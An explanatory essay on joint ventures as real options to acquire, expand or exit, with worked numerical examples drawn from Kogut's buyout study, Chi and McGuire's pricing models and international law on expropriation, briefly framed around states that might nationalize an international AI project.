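# Joint ventures as real options to acquire, expand or exit, and what this implies for an international AI project

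## Joint ventures, options and nationalization: the basic ideas

A joint venture is a separate business or project that two or more partners own. The fraction each partner owns is its equity share. For example, a carmaker and a chemicals firm might set up a battery company, each put in half the money, and split the profits and board seats equally. Firms form joint ventures to pool skills, to share a cost that no partner wants to pay alone, or to enter a country where a local partner knows the market.

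A joint venture can end with one partner buying the other's share and continuing as sole owner, with both selling to a third party, or with the partners dissolving the company and dividing what is left. Buyouts interest strategy researchers because the buyer has had years to watch the business from the inside before deciding. According to *Real Options* (Li, James and colleagues, 2007), the management scholar Bruce Kogut proposed in 1991 that a firm entering a joint venture obtains an option to expand or acquire later while it puts off full commitment.

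The same reasoning might apply to governments. Some writers have proposed an international AI project, in which several states would build advanced AI together, and a state might join partly because it could later take over the project's assets. Both uses of this reasoning rest on the theory of options, but the one for governments also depends on the law on states taking property.

### Calls and puts

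An option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something later on set terms. A right to buy is a call option, and a right to sell is a put option. The exercise price is what the holder pays or receives when using the right. The right ends after the expiry date.

*An Introduction to Options*, an investor bulletin from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, gives the example of a share that trades at $68 on 1 December. An investor pays $2.20 for a call with an exercise price of $70 that expires later that month. If the share climbs to $80, she can buy it for $70, which leaves her $7.80 ahead after the cost of the call. If the share is at $65 on the last day, she lets the call lapse and loses $2.20, the most she can lose however far the price falls. The holder of a put at $70 gains if the share drops to $60, because the seller of the put must still pay $70 for the share.

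The SEC lists a share's volatility among the factors that affect an option's price, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a share will be worth either $60 or $80 next month, with even chances. A call at $70 pays $10 half the time and nothing otherwise, so $5 on average. If the possible prices are instead $40 and $100, the share is still worth $70 on average, but the call pays $30 half the time, or $15 on average. The holder gains from the higher top price and loses nothing from the lower bottom price, since she wouldn't have exercised the call at $60 anyway. A wider spread also makes a put more valuable, because a put pays more when the price falls further. A later expiry date has a similar effect, because it gives the price more time to move.

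### From shares to business decisions

The idea spread from shares to business decisions through research on why companies don't borrow as much as they can, even though interest payments lower their tax bills. Stewart Myers (1976) addressed this question in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, an MIT working paper published as a journal article under the same title in 1977. He observed that part of a firm's value lies in investments it has not yet made, and wrote the firm's value as V = V(A) + V(G), where V(A) is the value of assets in place and V(G) is the present value of future opportunities. Because the firm can pass up those opportunities, Myers treated V(G) as the value of a set of options.

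Myers's simplest case is a firm that owns nothing except one investment opportunity. Next year it may spend an amount I on an asset worth V(s), where s is the outcome by then. The firm will invest only if V(s) is greater than I, so the opportunity is a call option with exercise price I on a real asset, such as a factory or a product, rather than a share. To value the opportunity today, Myers took V(s) − I for every outcome in which the firm invests, multiplied each by today's price of a dollar delivered in that outcome, and added up the results. The other outcomes contribute zero because the firm does not invest.

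This explains the debt puzzle. Suppose the asset costs $100 million and turns out to be worth $120 million, but the firm already owes its lenders $30 million, due after the investment. Shareholders who put up the $100 million would be left with $90 million, so they pass up a profitable opportunity. A firm whose value consists largely of such opportunities therefore does better to borrow less. The same problem can arise without debt, because whether anyone uses a real option depends on who pays the exercise price and who collects the gain, and in a venture with several owners these may be different parties.

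Myers called these opportunities "real options", and Trigeorgis and Reuer (2017), in *Real Options Theory in Strategic Management*, credit him with the term. It has since widened to cover any right to take a later business decision, such as expanding or leaving, that an earlier investment has created. Trigeorgis and Reuer list five basic types, two of which concern changing scale and switching between suppliers or production sites. Arguments about joint ventures rely mostly on the other three, the options to wait, to expand and to abandon.

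The option to wait is the easiest to overlook. A firm might be considering a $100 million plant that will prove by next year to be worth either $130 million or $80 million, with even chances. If it builds today, it can expect to gain $5 million, which is enough under the traditional rule of funding any project with a positive expected gain. If it waits and builds only on good news, it gains $30 million half the time, or $15 million on average, ignoring interest. Li and colleagues explain that to justify starting at once, a project's expected returns must therefore exceed its cost by the value of keeping the option open. They cite some evidence that firms behave this way. Guiso and Parigi found that among Italian manufacturers, a rise in uncertainty from the average to the 95th percentile went with a 15.3% fall in planned investment, at the same level of demand.

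Waiting only helps, though, if the uncertainty resolves whatever the investor does. Economists call this kind of uncertainty exogenous, and uncertainty about market demand is an example. Uncertainty about whether a new design can be made to work is endogenous, which means it resolves only through the investor's own actions. It gives a firm a reason to start, perhaps on a small scale.

A firm acquires an option to expand by spending a modest sum now for the right to spend a larger one later. In research, the usual example, the laboratory budget buys the option, and the cost of bringing the product to market is the exercise price. A small foothold in a foreign country can also give a firm an option to expand. The first outlay may look like a waste of money if judged alone. Trigeorgis and Reuer illustrate this type with a firm that enters a new or foreign market and has an option to buy its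 partner, as in the joint ventures Kogut describes.

The option to abandon is a put. Myers had already noted that a firm with an asset it could resell faces the reverse of the investment decision. Each year it compares the asset's value in use with what a buyer would pay, and sells if the buyer's price is higher. A good resale price makes a firm more willing to invest, since a failure would cost it less. Specialized equipment that no one else can use provides little of this protection.

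These options can conflict, because a firm that waits for better information may lose the chance to expand if a rival moves first. Greater uncertainty raises the value of both waiting and investing early, so theory alone can't determine which is better. Li and colleagues report that the evidence mostly shows uncertainty discouraging firms from entering new industries.

A traded option has a written price, a fixed date and a seller who must honor it, but many real options have none of these. Trigeorgis and Reuer point out that the terms may be vague, that the option may expire without warning when a competitor arrives, and that bargaining costs can make the option more expensive to exercise and reduce the gain. They also object to calling every possibility an option. Anyone may offer to buy a company, but only someone with a right or an advantage that others lack holds a call option on it.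 That right or advantage might come from a contract, an equity stake, or knowledge gained by doing the work.

### When a state takes property

A government can buy shares by agreement, like any other investor. Unlike a firm, it can also nationalize an asset, which means taking ownership or control of it, with or without compensating the owner for the loss. Lawyers often reserve "nationalization" for the takeover of a whole industry and use "expropriation" when a state takes a particular firm or plot of land. However, UNCTAD's *Expropriation* (2012), a guide from the United Nations body for trade and development, notes that people often use the terms interchangeably.

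In indirect expropriation, the state leaves the owner with legal title but deprives them of control of the investment, or of nearly all its value, sometimes through a series of small measures over several years. By contrast, a government normally owes no compensation to businesses that lose money because of ordinary regulation, such as a genuine and even-handed health or environmental rule.

International law allows a state to take property on four conditions, according to UNCTAD: a public purpose, no discrimination, due process of law, and compensation. The best-known statement of the rule is the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 1803 (XVII)*. According to the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*, a short history of the text, the Assembly adopted it on 14 December 1962 by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. The resolution is about natural resources, but its fourth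 paragraph covers nationalization in general terms. A state must base a taking on "public utility, security or the national interest" and pay the owner "appropriate compensation" in accordance with its own rules and international law. The paragraph contrasts these public grounds with individual and private interests, so it was evidently written with private owners in mind. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a share owned by another government.

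Both sides of an old quarrel over compensation could accept the word "appropriate". In 1938 Cordell Hull, the US Secretary of State, demanded payment for farmland that Mexico had taken from Americans. *Time* reported that Mexico's foreign secretary, Eduardo Hay, replied that no principle of international law required compensation, immediate or deferred, for expropriations "of a general and impersonal character". By then Mexico had also taken over American-owned oil properties. Two years later, the oil companies were still unpaid, and Hull wrote again. In *The Secretary of State to the Mexican Ambassador (Castillo Nájera)*, as the U.S. Department of State has published the letter, he accepted that a sovereign state may expropriate property for public purposes, but argued that doing so was legal only with "adequate, effective and prompt compensation" and was otherwise confiscation.

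The dispute over compensation resumed in the 1970s, after many former colonies had nationalized foreign companies. The General Assembly (1974) passed the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States, *Resolution 3281 (XXIX)*, by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The Charter still called for "appropriate" compensation, but it let the nationalizing state weigh whatever circumstances it considered relevant, and its clause on compensation no longer mentioned international law. It sent disputes to that state's own courts, under its own law, unless all the states concerned agreed otherwise.

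Investment treaties have since moved back towards the Hull formula. UNCTAD found that most of the recent ones require payment without delay, in a currency the owner can use, and of an amount reasonably related to market value. Many specify fair market value, roughly what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Where no treaty applies, the standard may still be "appropriate" compensation, which on some readings can be less than full value.

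Even under a treaty, it is hard to predict how much compensation a state will owe. UNCTAD's *Compensation and Damages in Investor-State Dispute Settlement Proceedings* (2024) reports that older treaties define the rules on compensation poorly, and that tribunals awarded over $100 million in more than a quarter of the cases investors won. Partly because of concern about inconsistent awards, the UN commission on trade law is considering draft guidelines on calculating damages, set out in UNCITRAL's *Possible reform of investor-State dispute settlement* (2025). Disputes over compensation also arise in rich countries and in industries other than oil. In July 2026 the Chinese group Jingye announced legal action for full compensation after Britain nationalized British Steel, as Ali (2026) reported in *Chinese firm seeks compensation after UK nationalizes British Steel*.

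Nationalization can be compared to a call option in which compensation is the exercise price, though none of these legal texts presents it that way. If the state must pay full market value on the day it takes the asset, the exercise price rises with the asset's value, and an option to buy an $80 share for $80 gives its holder no gain. The power to nationalize then has value only if the state can pay less than the market price, or if the asset is worth more to the state than to other buyers, as it might be for reasons of national security.

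A contractual option to buy shares can itself be property that a state must not take without compensation. UNCTAD describes the case of Eureko, a foreign investor that bought 30% of a Polish insurer when the government privatized it. Eureko later obtained a right to buy another 21%, which would have given it a majority. Poland refused to sell the additional shares, and successive ministers said they wanted to keep the company under majority Polish control. An arbitral tribunal held that Poland had expropriated Eureko's right to those shares and had discriminated against it as a foreign investor.

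Do firms really join ventures to hold options of this kind? And would states join an international AI project for the same reason, with nationalization in place of the buyout?

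## The case that a joint venture is an option to buy out the partner

Kogut recognized that firms also form joint ventures for reasons other than holding an option. In *Why Joint Ventures Die So Quickly*, an article for managers in Chief Executive, he named fear, profit and learning as the most common motives. Firms fear depending on another firm that might raise its prices or let quality slip once it is too late to switch. If both firms have money in a shared company, each stands to lose by breaking its word. Profit can come from lower costs, new products or weaker competition in an industry with few firms. Learning matters when a firm wants know-how that is hard to license because it lies in how a whole organization works.

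Those motives explain why firms start a venture. Kogut's 1991 paper, *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire*, deals with what the venture lets them do later. He argued that when a firm exercises its option to expand, it also acquires the venture. Before this, researchers had often portrayed the end of a joint venture as a failure to cooperate, as Tong, Reuer and Peng point out in *International Joint Ventures and the Value of Growth Options* (2008).

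### From a shared venture to sole ownership

Suppose the carmaker puts $40 million into the battery company and the chemicals firm puts in $60 million, instead of each paying half. The carmaker doesn't know how many electric cars it will sell in ten years. If it built a large battery factory alone and demand fell short, it would lose most of the cost, since few buyers want a half-empty factory. In the shared company it can lose at most $40 million. This limit on losses is the first half of Kogut's argument, as Tong and colleagues restate it.

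But the carmaker could avoid any loss by staying out of batteries until demand becomes clear. To justify the $40 million, the stake has to bring something that an onlooker doesn't get, and part of that is knowledge. Folta and Ferrier (1996), in *International Expansion Through Sequential Investment*, a study of partnerships in biotechnology, describe a shared stake as a cheap way to reduce endogenous uncertainty, the kind that waiting does not resolve. The carmaker can follow electric car sales from the outside, but it has to take part in making the batteries to find out whether the process works at scale and whether its engineers can work with the partner's. Folta and Ferrier add that this experience helps the firm value the partner's assets if it later wants to buy them.

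Kogut gives the example of Honeywell and Ericsson, which together developed a telephone switch for American offices. Honeywell knew which software features American users wanted and could run a development facility in the United States. Ericsson had the switch technology and years of experience selling it in other countries. Together they made a product fully adapted to the American market, and each firm could watch how the other did its part of the work.

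The carmaker is also better placed than an outsider when demand for batteries takes off. It already owns part of a working business, with a plant and trained staff, while an outsider would have to start from scratch or persuade both owners to sell.

Now suppose demand does take off, and the first plant is too small. A second one will cost more than the partners have put in so far, and they have to decide who pays for it. If both contribute in proportion to their shares, nothing else needs to change. But the chemicals firm may have better uses for its money, or may be less confident about electric cars. The carmaker could then pay for the whole plant, but it would want a larger share of the profits in return. The need for new capital makes the partners renegotiate an ownership split they might otherwise have left alone, which is why Kogut expected expansion and acquisition to happen together.

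In that negotiation, the partner who values the venture more should end up with it. The partners can value it differently because they can do different things with it. The carmaker can put the batteries in its own cars and apply what it has learned in its other factories, while the chemicals firm may receive only dividends. Suppose the venture is now worth $160 million to the carmaker and $130 million to the chemicals firm. The chemicals firm's 60% share is then worth $96 million to the carmaker but only $78 million to the chemicals firm. Both gain from a sale at any price between those two figures. At $87 million, each gains $9 million.

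This also explains why the seller agrees. The chemicals firm paid $60 million for its share, leaves with $87 million, and doesn't have to help pay for the second plant. Writing for managers, Kogut said the partner who sells "walks away with the capital gains". He saw an acquisition as evidence that someone placed a higher value on the venture, and much less as a sign of business failure or conflict. He thought dissolution was the outcome that indicated failure or a basic conflict between the partners.

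Ankura's *At-Will Exit in JV Agreements*, a consultancy's analysis of the exit terms in 81 joint ventures, reports that most joint ventures end with one partner buying out the others, and puts their median life at ten years. One of its examples is Yandex, the Russian internet company, which announced that it was acquiring Uber's stakes in their food, delivery and self-driving ventures. Yandex had also secured a $2 billion call option on Uber's stake in their ride-hailing business. But buyouts can be common even if few partners enter a joint venture planning one.

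A venture between the engineering companies ABB and Westinghouse is better evidence of planning, because the two firms agreed in advance on how Westinghouse might leave. According to Kogut, their contract gave ABB a call option to buy the venture and Westinghouse a put option to sell it. Kogut thought Westinghouse probably would leave, and that it had entered the venture either because it could not yet commit to selling or because it was helping ABB until ABB could run the American operations alone. He suggested judging such a venture by comparing its return with what the firm would have earned by selling the business outright. By that standard, a venture that ends after five years in a sale at a good price has succeeded.

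### What the right to buy is worth

Tong and colleagues express the gain from a buyout in a short formula. Let *a* be the share of the venture that the firm already owns, V the value that it places on the entire venture, and P the price of the remaining shares. By buying them, the firm gains

(1 − a)V − P

and it should buy only if this is more than zero. Otherwise it keeps its share and holds the option open. The formula has (1 − a) in it because the firm already owns the fraction *a*, so the purchase brings it only the rest.

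Suppose the contract lets the carmaker buy the chemicals firm's 60% next year for $60 million, which is what that share is worth today. By then, the venture will be worth either $160 million or $40 million, with equal probability. If it is worth $160 million, the 60% is worth $96 million, so the carmaker buys it and gains $36 million. If it is worth $40 million, the 60% is worth $24 million, so the carmaker declines to buy and gains nothing. Ignoring interest, the option is therefore worth $18 million today, the average of the two gains.

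A firm that buys the entire venture for $100 million at the start gains $60 million in the good case and loses $60 million in the bad one. The carmaker also gains $60 million in the good case, $24 million from the rise in the value of its first share and $36 million from the buyout. In the bad case, however, it loses only $24 million, from the fall in the value of its first share.

A wider spread of outcomes makes the option more valuable, as it does for a call on a traded share. If the venture will be worth either $190 million or $10 million, its average value is still $100 million. But in the good case, the remaining 60% is worth $114 million, the buyout gains $54 million, and the option is worth $27 million instead of $18 million. Tong and colleagues credit Kogut with observing that a firm in this position exploits uncertainty that other investors would try to avoid. They expected options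 to be most valuable in ventures outside a firm's main business, where firms know less about how valuable new skills will be, and in emerging economies.

The option is also worth more if the firm starts with a smaller share, because the firm can then buy more at the old price. The table uses the earlier outcomes of $160 million or $40 million, and assumes that the firm can always buy the rest for what it is worth today. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

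| First share | Cost of first share | Loss on first share in the bad case | Price of the rest | Gain from the buyout in the good case | Value of the option today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 12 | 80 | 48 | 24 |
| 40% | 40 | 24 | 60 | 36 | 18 |
| 60% | 60 | 36 | 40 | 24 | 12 |
| 80% | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| 100% | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The firm comes out $60 million ahead in the good case whatever its initial share, and a smaller share only reduces its loss in the bad case. Tong and colleagues concluded that a stake of less than 50% may be a better way to hold a growth option than a larger one, and then tested this.

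The formula, though, assumes that the firm has the right to buy at price P, however small its first share. Taken literally, it implies that a firm should buy as little as possible, since even a 1% share would come with an option worth almost $30 million. In practice, a 1% owner might have no seat on the board, learn little about the business, and have hardly any better claim on the other 99% than a stranger would. A firm that pays for a larger first share may partly be buying the knowledge and influence that make a later purchase possible.

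The formula also leaves out the value of the option to wait, which a firm gives up when it buys. *Real Options in Sequential Stock Acquisitions* (Iriyama, 2009) gives a stricter rule, under which the firm should buy only when the value of what it is buying, minus the value of keeping the option open, exceeds the price.

In the good case, the venture has risen to $160 million and the carmaker would gain $36 million by buying now. Suppose it can keep the same right for another year, during which the venture's value will either rise to $256 million or fall to $64 million, with even chances. If the value rises, the remaining 60% will be worth $153.6 million and the buyout will gain $93.6 million. If it falls, the carmaker won't buy. Waiting is therefore worth $46.8 million on average, more than the $36 million from buying now.

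Suppose instead that the market has settled down, and that next year the venture will be worth either $170 million or $150 million. The carmaker would buy in both cases, gaining $42 million or $30 million, so waiting is worth $36 million on average, the same as buying now. Any small disadvantage to waiting would therefore make buying now the better choice. While the carmaker waits, the chemicals firm keeps collecting 60% of the profits. And if the venture can't grow until the partners have settled who will pay for the second plant, a competitor may build one first. Iriyama accordingly names two things that should trigger a buyout, a rise in the venture's value and a fall in the uncertainty about it.

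The contract in the example so far fixes the price at $60 million. This is an explicit option, a right to buy the partner's share that is written into the agreement. Kogut did not think a joint venture needed one. In a passage that Iriyama quotes, he warned readers not to confuse a legal clause on acquisition rights with the real option itself, which he said lay in "the economic opportunities to expand and grow in the future". Iriyama notes that most contracts contain no such clause, and the partners settle later whether one of them will buy, when, and at what price. Each partner in such a venture holds an implicit option, a chance to buy that no contract guarantees.

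Whether the option is explicit or implicit affects who gets the $36 million. Suppose the chemicals firm values the venture as highly as the carmaker does. An explicit option requires it to sell a share worth $96 million for $60 million, and it is unlikely to have agreed to that without getting something in return at the start. With an implicit option, it can ask for a price close to $96 million, which removes much of the carmaker's gain. For this reason, Chi (2000), in *Option to acquire or divest a joint venture*, modeled prices fixed in the contract separately from prices negotiated later.

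### Kogut's test on 92 ventures

Kogut hypothesized that if firms hold joint ventures as options to expand, an acquisition should come when a signal from the product market indicates that the venture has become more valuable. He tested this on 92 manufacturing joint ventures in the United States, distinguishing those that ended in an acquisition from those the partners dissolved.

As Iriyama explains it, Kogut assumed that managers compare what they see with a baseline forecast, and he took the market's departure from its long-run trend as the sign that they would revise their valuation of the venture. Suppose shipments of a product have grown by 5% a year for a decade. If they grow by another 5% this year, the partners have no reason to revise their valuation, because they expected this growth when they set up the venture and decided what to pay for their shares. If shipments grow by 12%,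 the venture is probably worth more than they thought. When the market falls below its trend, the same measure is negative and shows an unexpected shortfall.

To connect these surprises with what happened to the ventures, Kogut used a hazard model, which he describes as most common in medical research. It starts from the hazard rate, the number of ventures that end in a given year divided by the number that could have ended in that year. As an invented example, suppose 8 of the 92 ventures end in their first year and 10 in their second, leaving 74. If 4 of these are too new to have reached a third year, 70 are at risk in year three. If 7 of those 70 end that year, the hazard rate is 10%.

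The model then estimates how much a factor raises or lowers the rate. Kogut compares this with studies of how much smoking increases the likelihood of cancer. For example, a hazard rate of 10% might rise to 15% in years when the market grows faster than expected. The method suits joint ventures because many are still running when the researcher stops collecting data. A simple count of endings would either leave these ventures out or treat them as if they never end. A hazard model counts a venture still running after six years as six years in which a buyout could have happened but did not.

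Kogut found that unexpected growth in the product market made an acquisition more likely, while unexpected shortfalls had no effect on the likelihood of dissolution. He took this asymmetry as strong evidence that joint ventures are options to expand.

If partners ran a joint venture like any other plant, keeping it open in good years and closing it in bad ones, shortfalls should have led to more dissolutions. The same would be true if surprises of any kind strained the partners' relationship enough to end it. But a firm that holds a call option on its partner's share has reason to buy after good news, while bad news only gives it reason to wait. Leaving wouldn't recover the money it spent on its first share. If the battery company's value as a running business has fallen to $40 million, and its equipment would sell for $25 million, closing it would destroy $15 million and end any chance of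 buying out the partner after a recovery.

The evidence that good surprises raise the rate of buyouts is stronger than the evidence that bad surprises leave the rate of dissolutions unchanged. The second result is only a failure to find an effect, and a study of 92 ventures, of which only some dissolved, could easily miss a moderate one. Partners may also take several bad years to give up on a venture, in which case a shortfall in any one year would predict little about dissolution. And the signal measures the market for a product, so it can miss a venture that is failing in a healthy industry or doing well in a poor one.

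A simpler explanation for the first half is that firms may buy more companies of every kind when their markets are booming, because they have more cash and confidence. Comparing partner buyouts with acquisitions of independent firms in the same industries would help to settle this. If surprise growth raised the rate of partner buyouts more than the rate of ordinary takeovers, the boom alone could not easily explain the difference.

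Kogut also found that acquisitions were more likely in concentrated industries, where a few firms dominate. He says firms in these industries form joint ventures to restrict output and so avoid a price war, or because they can no longer manage alone but aren't ready to leave completely. Neither reason is a plan to expand. ABB and Westinghouse worked in a concentrated, mature industry. Kogut argued that if their venture ended, the industry would be better off with one partner taking over the operation than with both building new plants. A buyout there could be the last step in an orderly exit from a market with almost no growth.

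Dissolution had quite different causes. One main factor, in Kogut's account, was whether the partners had other business agreements with each other. Those that did were less likely to dissolve the venture, apparently because a break would have put their other dealings at risk. *The Stability of Joint Ventures* (Kogut, 1989) had also used a hazard model to study this influence, with questionnaires and industry data to separate the effect of long-term relationships from that of rivalry between the partners. These relationships help to explain why weak markets did not lead to more dissolutions. Partners that stay together for the sake of their other business will put up with a disappointing year whether or not they hope to buy each other out.

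Another difficulty is that the test does not identify the buyer. Iriyama points out that Kogut did not address which partner acquires the other's share. Kogut's description of acquisitions in the article for managers even allows for an outside buyer, in which case neither partner would be exercising an option to buy. When the market grows unexpectedly, both partners have a reason to want the whole venture. A firm that joined in order to buy might end up selling because its partner could make more of the business or had a stronger negotiating position.

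Iriyama also objects that Kogut considered only call options. If each partner may also be able to sell its share, bad news can lead to a buyout too, when one partner wants to leave and the other is willing to take over. Iriyama cites DaimlerChrysler, which in 2005 bought Mitsubishi Motors' remaining stake in their Japanese truck venture as the truck market in Japan and the rest of Asia stagnated. For Mitsubishi, this was closer to exercising a put than to honoring a call. In his article for managers, Kogut allows for such cases, concluding that ventures are often options "to divest or to expand depending on the market". But a researcher who knows only that a buyout took place can't tell whether a partner exercised a call or a put.

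Above all, we can't tell from Kogut's data why the partners formed their ventures. A firm might join a venture only to share the cost of a plant, with no thought of buying out its partner. If the market then grew much faster than expected and the plant had to expand, the firm might find that it valued the venture more than its partner did and make an offer. In the data, it would look the same as a firm that had planned the purchase from the start. Evidence of intention has to come from what firms do before they know how the market will turn out: which contract terms they insist on, how large a share they take, and whether they choose joint ventures more often when the future is hard to predict.

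## The case that the option has value only on certain terms

A carmaker that joins a battery venture to buy it later must at some point agree with its partner on who may buy and at what price. Kogut thought the partners could settle both questions after the venture had grown. Tailan Chi, a business professor who has modeled joint ventures with several co-authors, found that the option's value depends on what they agree. The terms can also be evidence of what the partners intended, since a firm that plans a purchase from the start has a reason to negotiate the terms then.

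Chi and McGuire (1996), in *Collaborative Ventures and Value of Learning*, modeled a multinational firm that enters a new market with a local partner. The venture will turn out to have either a high value or a low one, and the multinational doesn't know which when it signs. Once it finds out, it can buy its partner's share, carry on, or sell its own share. If *s* is the multinational's share, x the value of the venture and I₀ the initial investment, these choices are worth

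x − (1 − s)aI₀, sx and sbI₀

and the firm picks the largest. The multipliers *a* and *b* set the prices for buying and selling, but they also cover effects that no price includes. Buying may cost the multinational its access to the partner's skills, which makes *a* higher, or it may stop know-how from leaking to the partner, which makes *a* lower.

Leaving those effects aside, the gain from a buyout in Kogut's account is the value of the first choice minus the value of the second. Chi and McGuire then worked out what the other partner receives.

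### A price fixed in advance or bargained later

In the battery venture, the carmaker's right to buy the other 60% for $60 million was worth $18 million at the outset, because the carmaker gains $36 million if the business turns out to be worth $160 million and nothing if it is worth $40 million. The option costs the chemicals firm the same $18 million on average, because in the good case it gives up a share worth $96 million for $60 million.

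The chemicals firm will therefore want about $18 million for granting the option. Chi and McGuire note that this payment need not appear in the contract, because the carmaker can concede on another term instead. After the carmaker has paid, neither firm expects to gain from the option.

Bargaining later doesn't help if both firms value the 60% at $96 million, since a sale at that price makes neither of them better off. Chi and McGuire conclude that, whether the partners set the price early or late, the option adds nothing to their combined wealth if they will agree on the venture's value. They make an exception where one partner dislikes risk more than the other, since it might then pay for protection that the other can provide cheaply.

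Now suppose that in the good case the venture is worth $200 million to the carmaker, which can use the battery technology in its other factories, and $160 million to the chemicals firm. The 60% is worth $120 million to the carmaker and $96 million to its partner, so a sale creates a surplus of $24 million. The table compares the two ways of setting the price, with amounts in millions of dollars. It assumes that partners who bargain later split any surplus equally.

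| Value of the whole venture to the carmaker | How the partners set the price | Price of the 60% | Carmaker's gain | Chemicals firm's gain | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | Fixed in the contract | 60 | 36 | −36 | 0 |
| 160 | Bargained later | 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | Fixed in the contract | 60 | 60 | −36 | 24 |
| 200 | Bargained later | 108 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The combined gain depends only on how far apart the two valuations are, and the price determines who gets it. (The combined gain would be $40 million if the carmaker could realize the extra value only as sole owner, because the purchase would then also raise the value of the 40% it already has.) With a fixed price, the option is now worth $30 million to the carmaker at the outset and still costs the chemicals firm $18 million, so any payment between these amounts leaves both firms better off.

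A fixed price can also give the partner who values the venture less a reason to buy it. Suppose the chemicals firm values the venture at $200 million and the carmaker values it at only $160 million. The carmaker still gains $36 million by using its right to buy the chemicals firm's share for $60 million, but the chemicals firm values that share at $120 million, so it loses $60 million. The chemicals firm would pay up to $60 million for the carmaker to give up its right, and the carmaker would accept anything above $36 million. The holder of an explicit option can therefore profit from it without buying or selling a share.

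In his 2000 model, Chi examined further how each of the two ways of setting the price changes the option's value and each partner's payoff. He also considered how an option might affect the way partners initially structure the venture, and stated his main results as 12 testable propositions.

### When partners expect to disagree about value

Partners may expect their valuations to differ without knowing which of them will value the venture more. Chi and McGuire's example is a venture with two equal owners, each equally likely to value it high or low, independently of the other. There is therefore a 50% chance that their valuations will differ. If one values the venture at $160 million and the other at $40 million, and they trade at the midpoint of $100 million for the whole venture, the buyer pays $50 million for a half that it values at $80 million and the seller values at $20 million. Each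 gains $30 million, so the prospect of a sale is worth $15 million to each when they sign.

IBM and Apple formed a venture of this sort, Taligent, to develop an operating system for their next personal computers. The product turned out to fit IBM's technology better than Apple's, and the venture became part of IBM.

Chi and McGuire show that an option to buy or sell creates value for the partners if, and only if, they foresee that their valuations may diverge. Kogut had already observed that a difference in valuation is the likely reason for a buyout. Chi and McGuire add that expecting such a difference can itself be a motive for forming the venture. If nobody foresaw the divergence that preceded a buyout, the buyout is not evidence that the partners formed the venture for the option.

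In a venture like Taligent, either partner might turn out to be the natural buyer, so there is no reason to give only one of them the right to buy. Naming a single holder in the contract makes sense only if the partners differ in a way they can see at the start. For example, one partner may be unlikely ever to value the venture more than the other does, or may be slower to learn what the other knows.

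But suppose only the carmaker realizes at the start that the venture could be worth $200 million to it, while the chemicals firm expects both to value it at $160 million. The chemicals firm will grant the call option for about $18 million, although the option is worth $30 million to the carmaker. If the partners leave the price until later, the chemicals firm may have noticed how well the batteries suit the carmaker's business, and it can ask for part of the surplus. So a firm with a private plan to buy has a reason to fix the price early, though asking for a call option might reveal the plan.

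Without such a plan, it is less obvious why the partners would fix a price at the start, when they know least about what they are pricing. Chi and McGuire argue that they do so because one of them expects its bargaining position to weaken. If the chemicals firm will spend five years teaching the carmaker's engineers to make batteries, the carmaker will need the chemicals firm less by the end. The chemicals firm may therefore refuse to join unless the two settle the price first.

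A call option can also help a buyer who doesn't yet trust what it is buying. A firm that sells production know-how understands its quality better than the buyer does, and once paid, it has little reason to train the buyer's staff properly. Chi and McGuire suggest giving the seller a large first share, so that most of its early income comes from the venture's profits, and giving the buyer a call option that it need not use if the training disappoints. But the buyer can learn what it wants and then leave, or demand a lower price. The arrangement works better for machinery than for knowledge, and better where patents and contracts protect the knowledge well.

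Chi and McGuire predict from this which firm will hold the call. Where the law protects technology poorly, they expect the multinational that brings the technology to demand the right to buy. Where protection is good, they think the local firm is more likely to hold that right, as a way of acquiring the technology. They also expect option clauses to be more common when the product is new to the market or the partners have never worked together. A firm with a fixed-price call, they expect, will take a smaller initial stake.

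Tong and Li (2013) found that in international joint ventures, the partner whose business complements the venture more, and which has more experience of such ventures, is more likely to hold the call option. They also found that a firm tends to get either a call option or a larger initial share. Both results fit the view that firms write explicit options when they can see in advance which partner is more likely to want the whole venture. But the second result could also arise because both terms are valuable concessions, and a firm with limited bargaining power may be able to obtain only one.

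### What partners write into their contracts

Most partners don't fix a price in advance, so *A Dynamic Model of the Choice of Mode for Exploiting Complementary Capabilities* (Chi and Seth, 2009) models a price that the partners negotiate later. It cites *Real Options in International Joint Ventures* (Reuer and Tong, 2005) among the studies of what leads firms to write flexible contracts, including those with option clauses.

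An implicit option saves the partners a difficult negotiation at the start, but it gives each of them a reason to maneuver for a stronger position in the later bargain while the venture is running. Chi and Seth subtract the cost of this maneuvering from the venture's profits. Partly for this reason, they find that uncertainty can make a joint venture either more or less attractive than an outright acquisition or a license. They also question the common warning that the slower learner will lose out, because a difference in learning speed may lead the partners to value the venture differently, and under some conditions both can gain from that.

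Ankura's 81 agreements show what partners write instead of fixed prices. About 60% allow at-will exit, meaning a partner may leave without a trigger such as a breach or bankruptcy. Of these, 44% forbid such an exit for an initial period, typically five years. Calls, puts and buy-sell clauses together appear in only 5% of the agreements that allow at-will exit, or two or three contracts. Explicit options are more common than that figure suggests, because partners more often write puts and calls for particular events, such as a default or a change in who controls one of the owners.

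More than half of the agreements with at-will exit include a right of first refusal. If the chemicals firm finds an outside buyer for its 60% stake, it must let the carmaker match the price. Another 27% include a right of first offer, which requires the chemicals firm to invite an offer from the carmaker before it negotiates with outsiders. Neither right is a call option in the usual sense, because the carmaker can't use it until its partner decides to sell, and there is no fixed price that would let the carmaker profit if the venture does well.

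These rights can still affect the price. Ankura notes that a right of first refusal discourages outside bidders, who may spend months on a deal only to see the partner take it. Limits on who may buy can have a stronger effect. In one industrial venture with three equal owners, the contract ruled out so many outside buyers that when two owners wanted to leave, the third bought their shares for a tiny fraction of their value. A partner can thus get something close to a cheap call option even if the contract doesn't include one.

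Some contracts do reflect a planned buyout. Ankura describes a Middle Eastern aerospace and defense venture in which a government-affiliated local company held 60% and an international firm 40%. The partners always intended the local company to become the sole owner once it had learned enough, and they gave it a right of first refusal to make the purchase easier. In most exits, though, the partners use the written terms as a starting point for negotiation rather than following them step by step.

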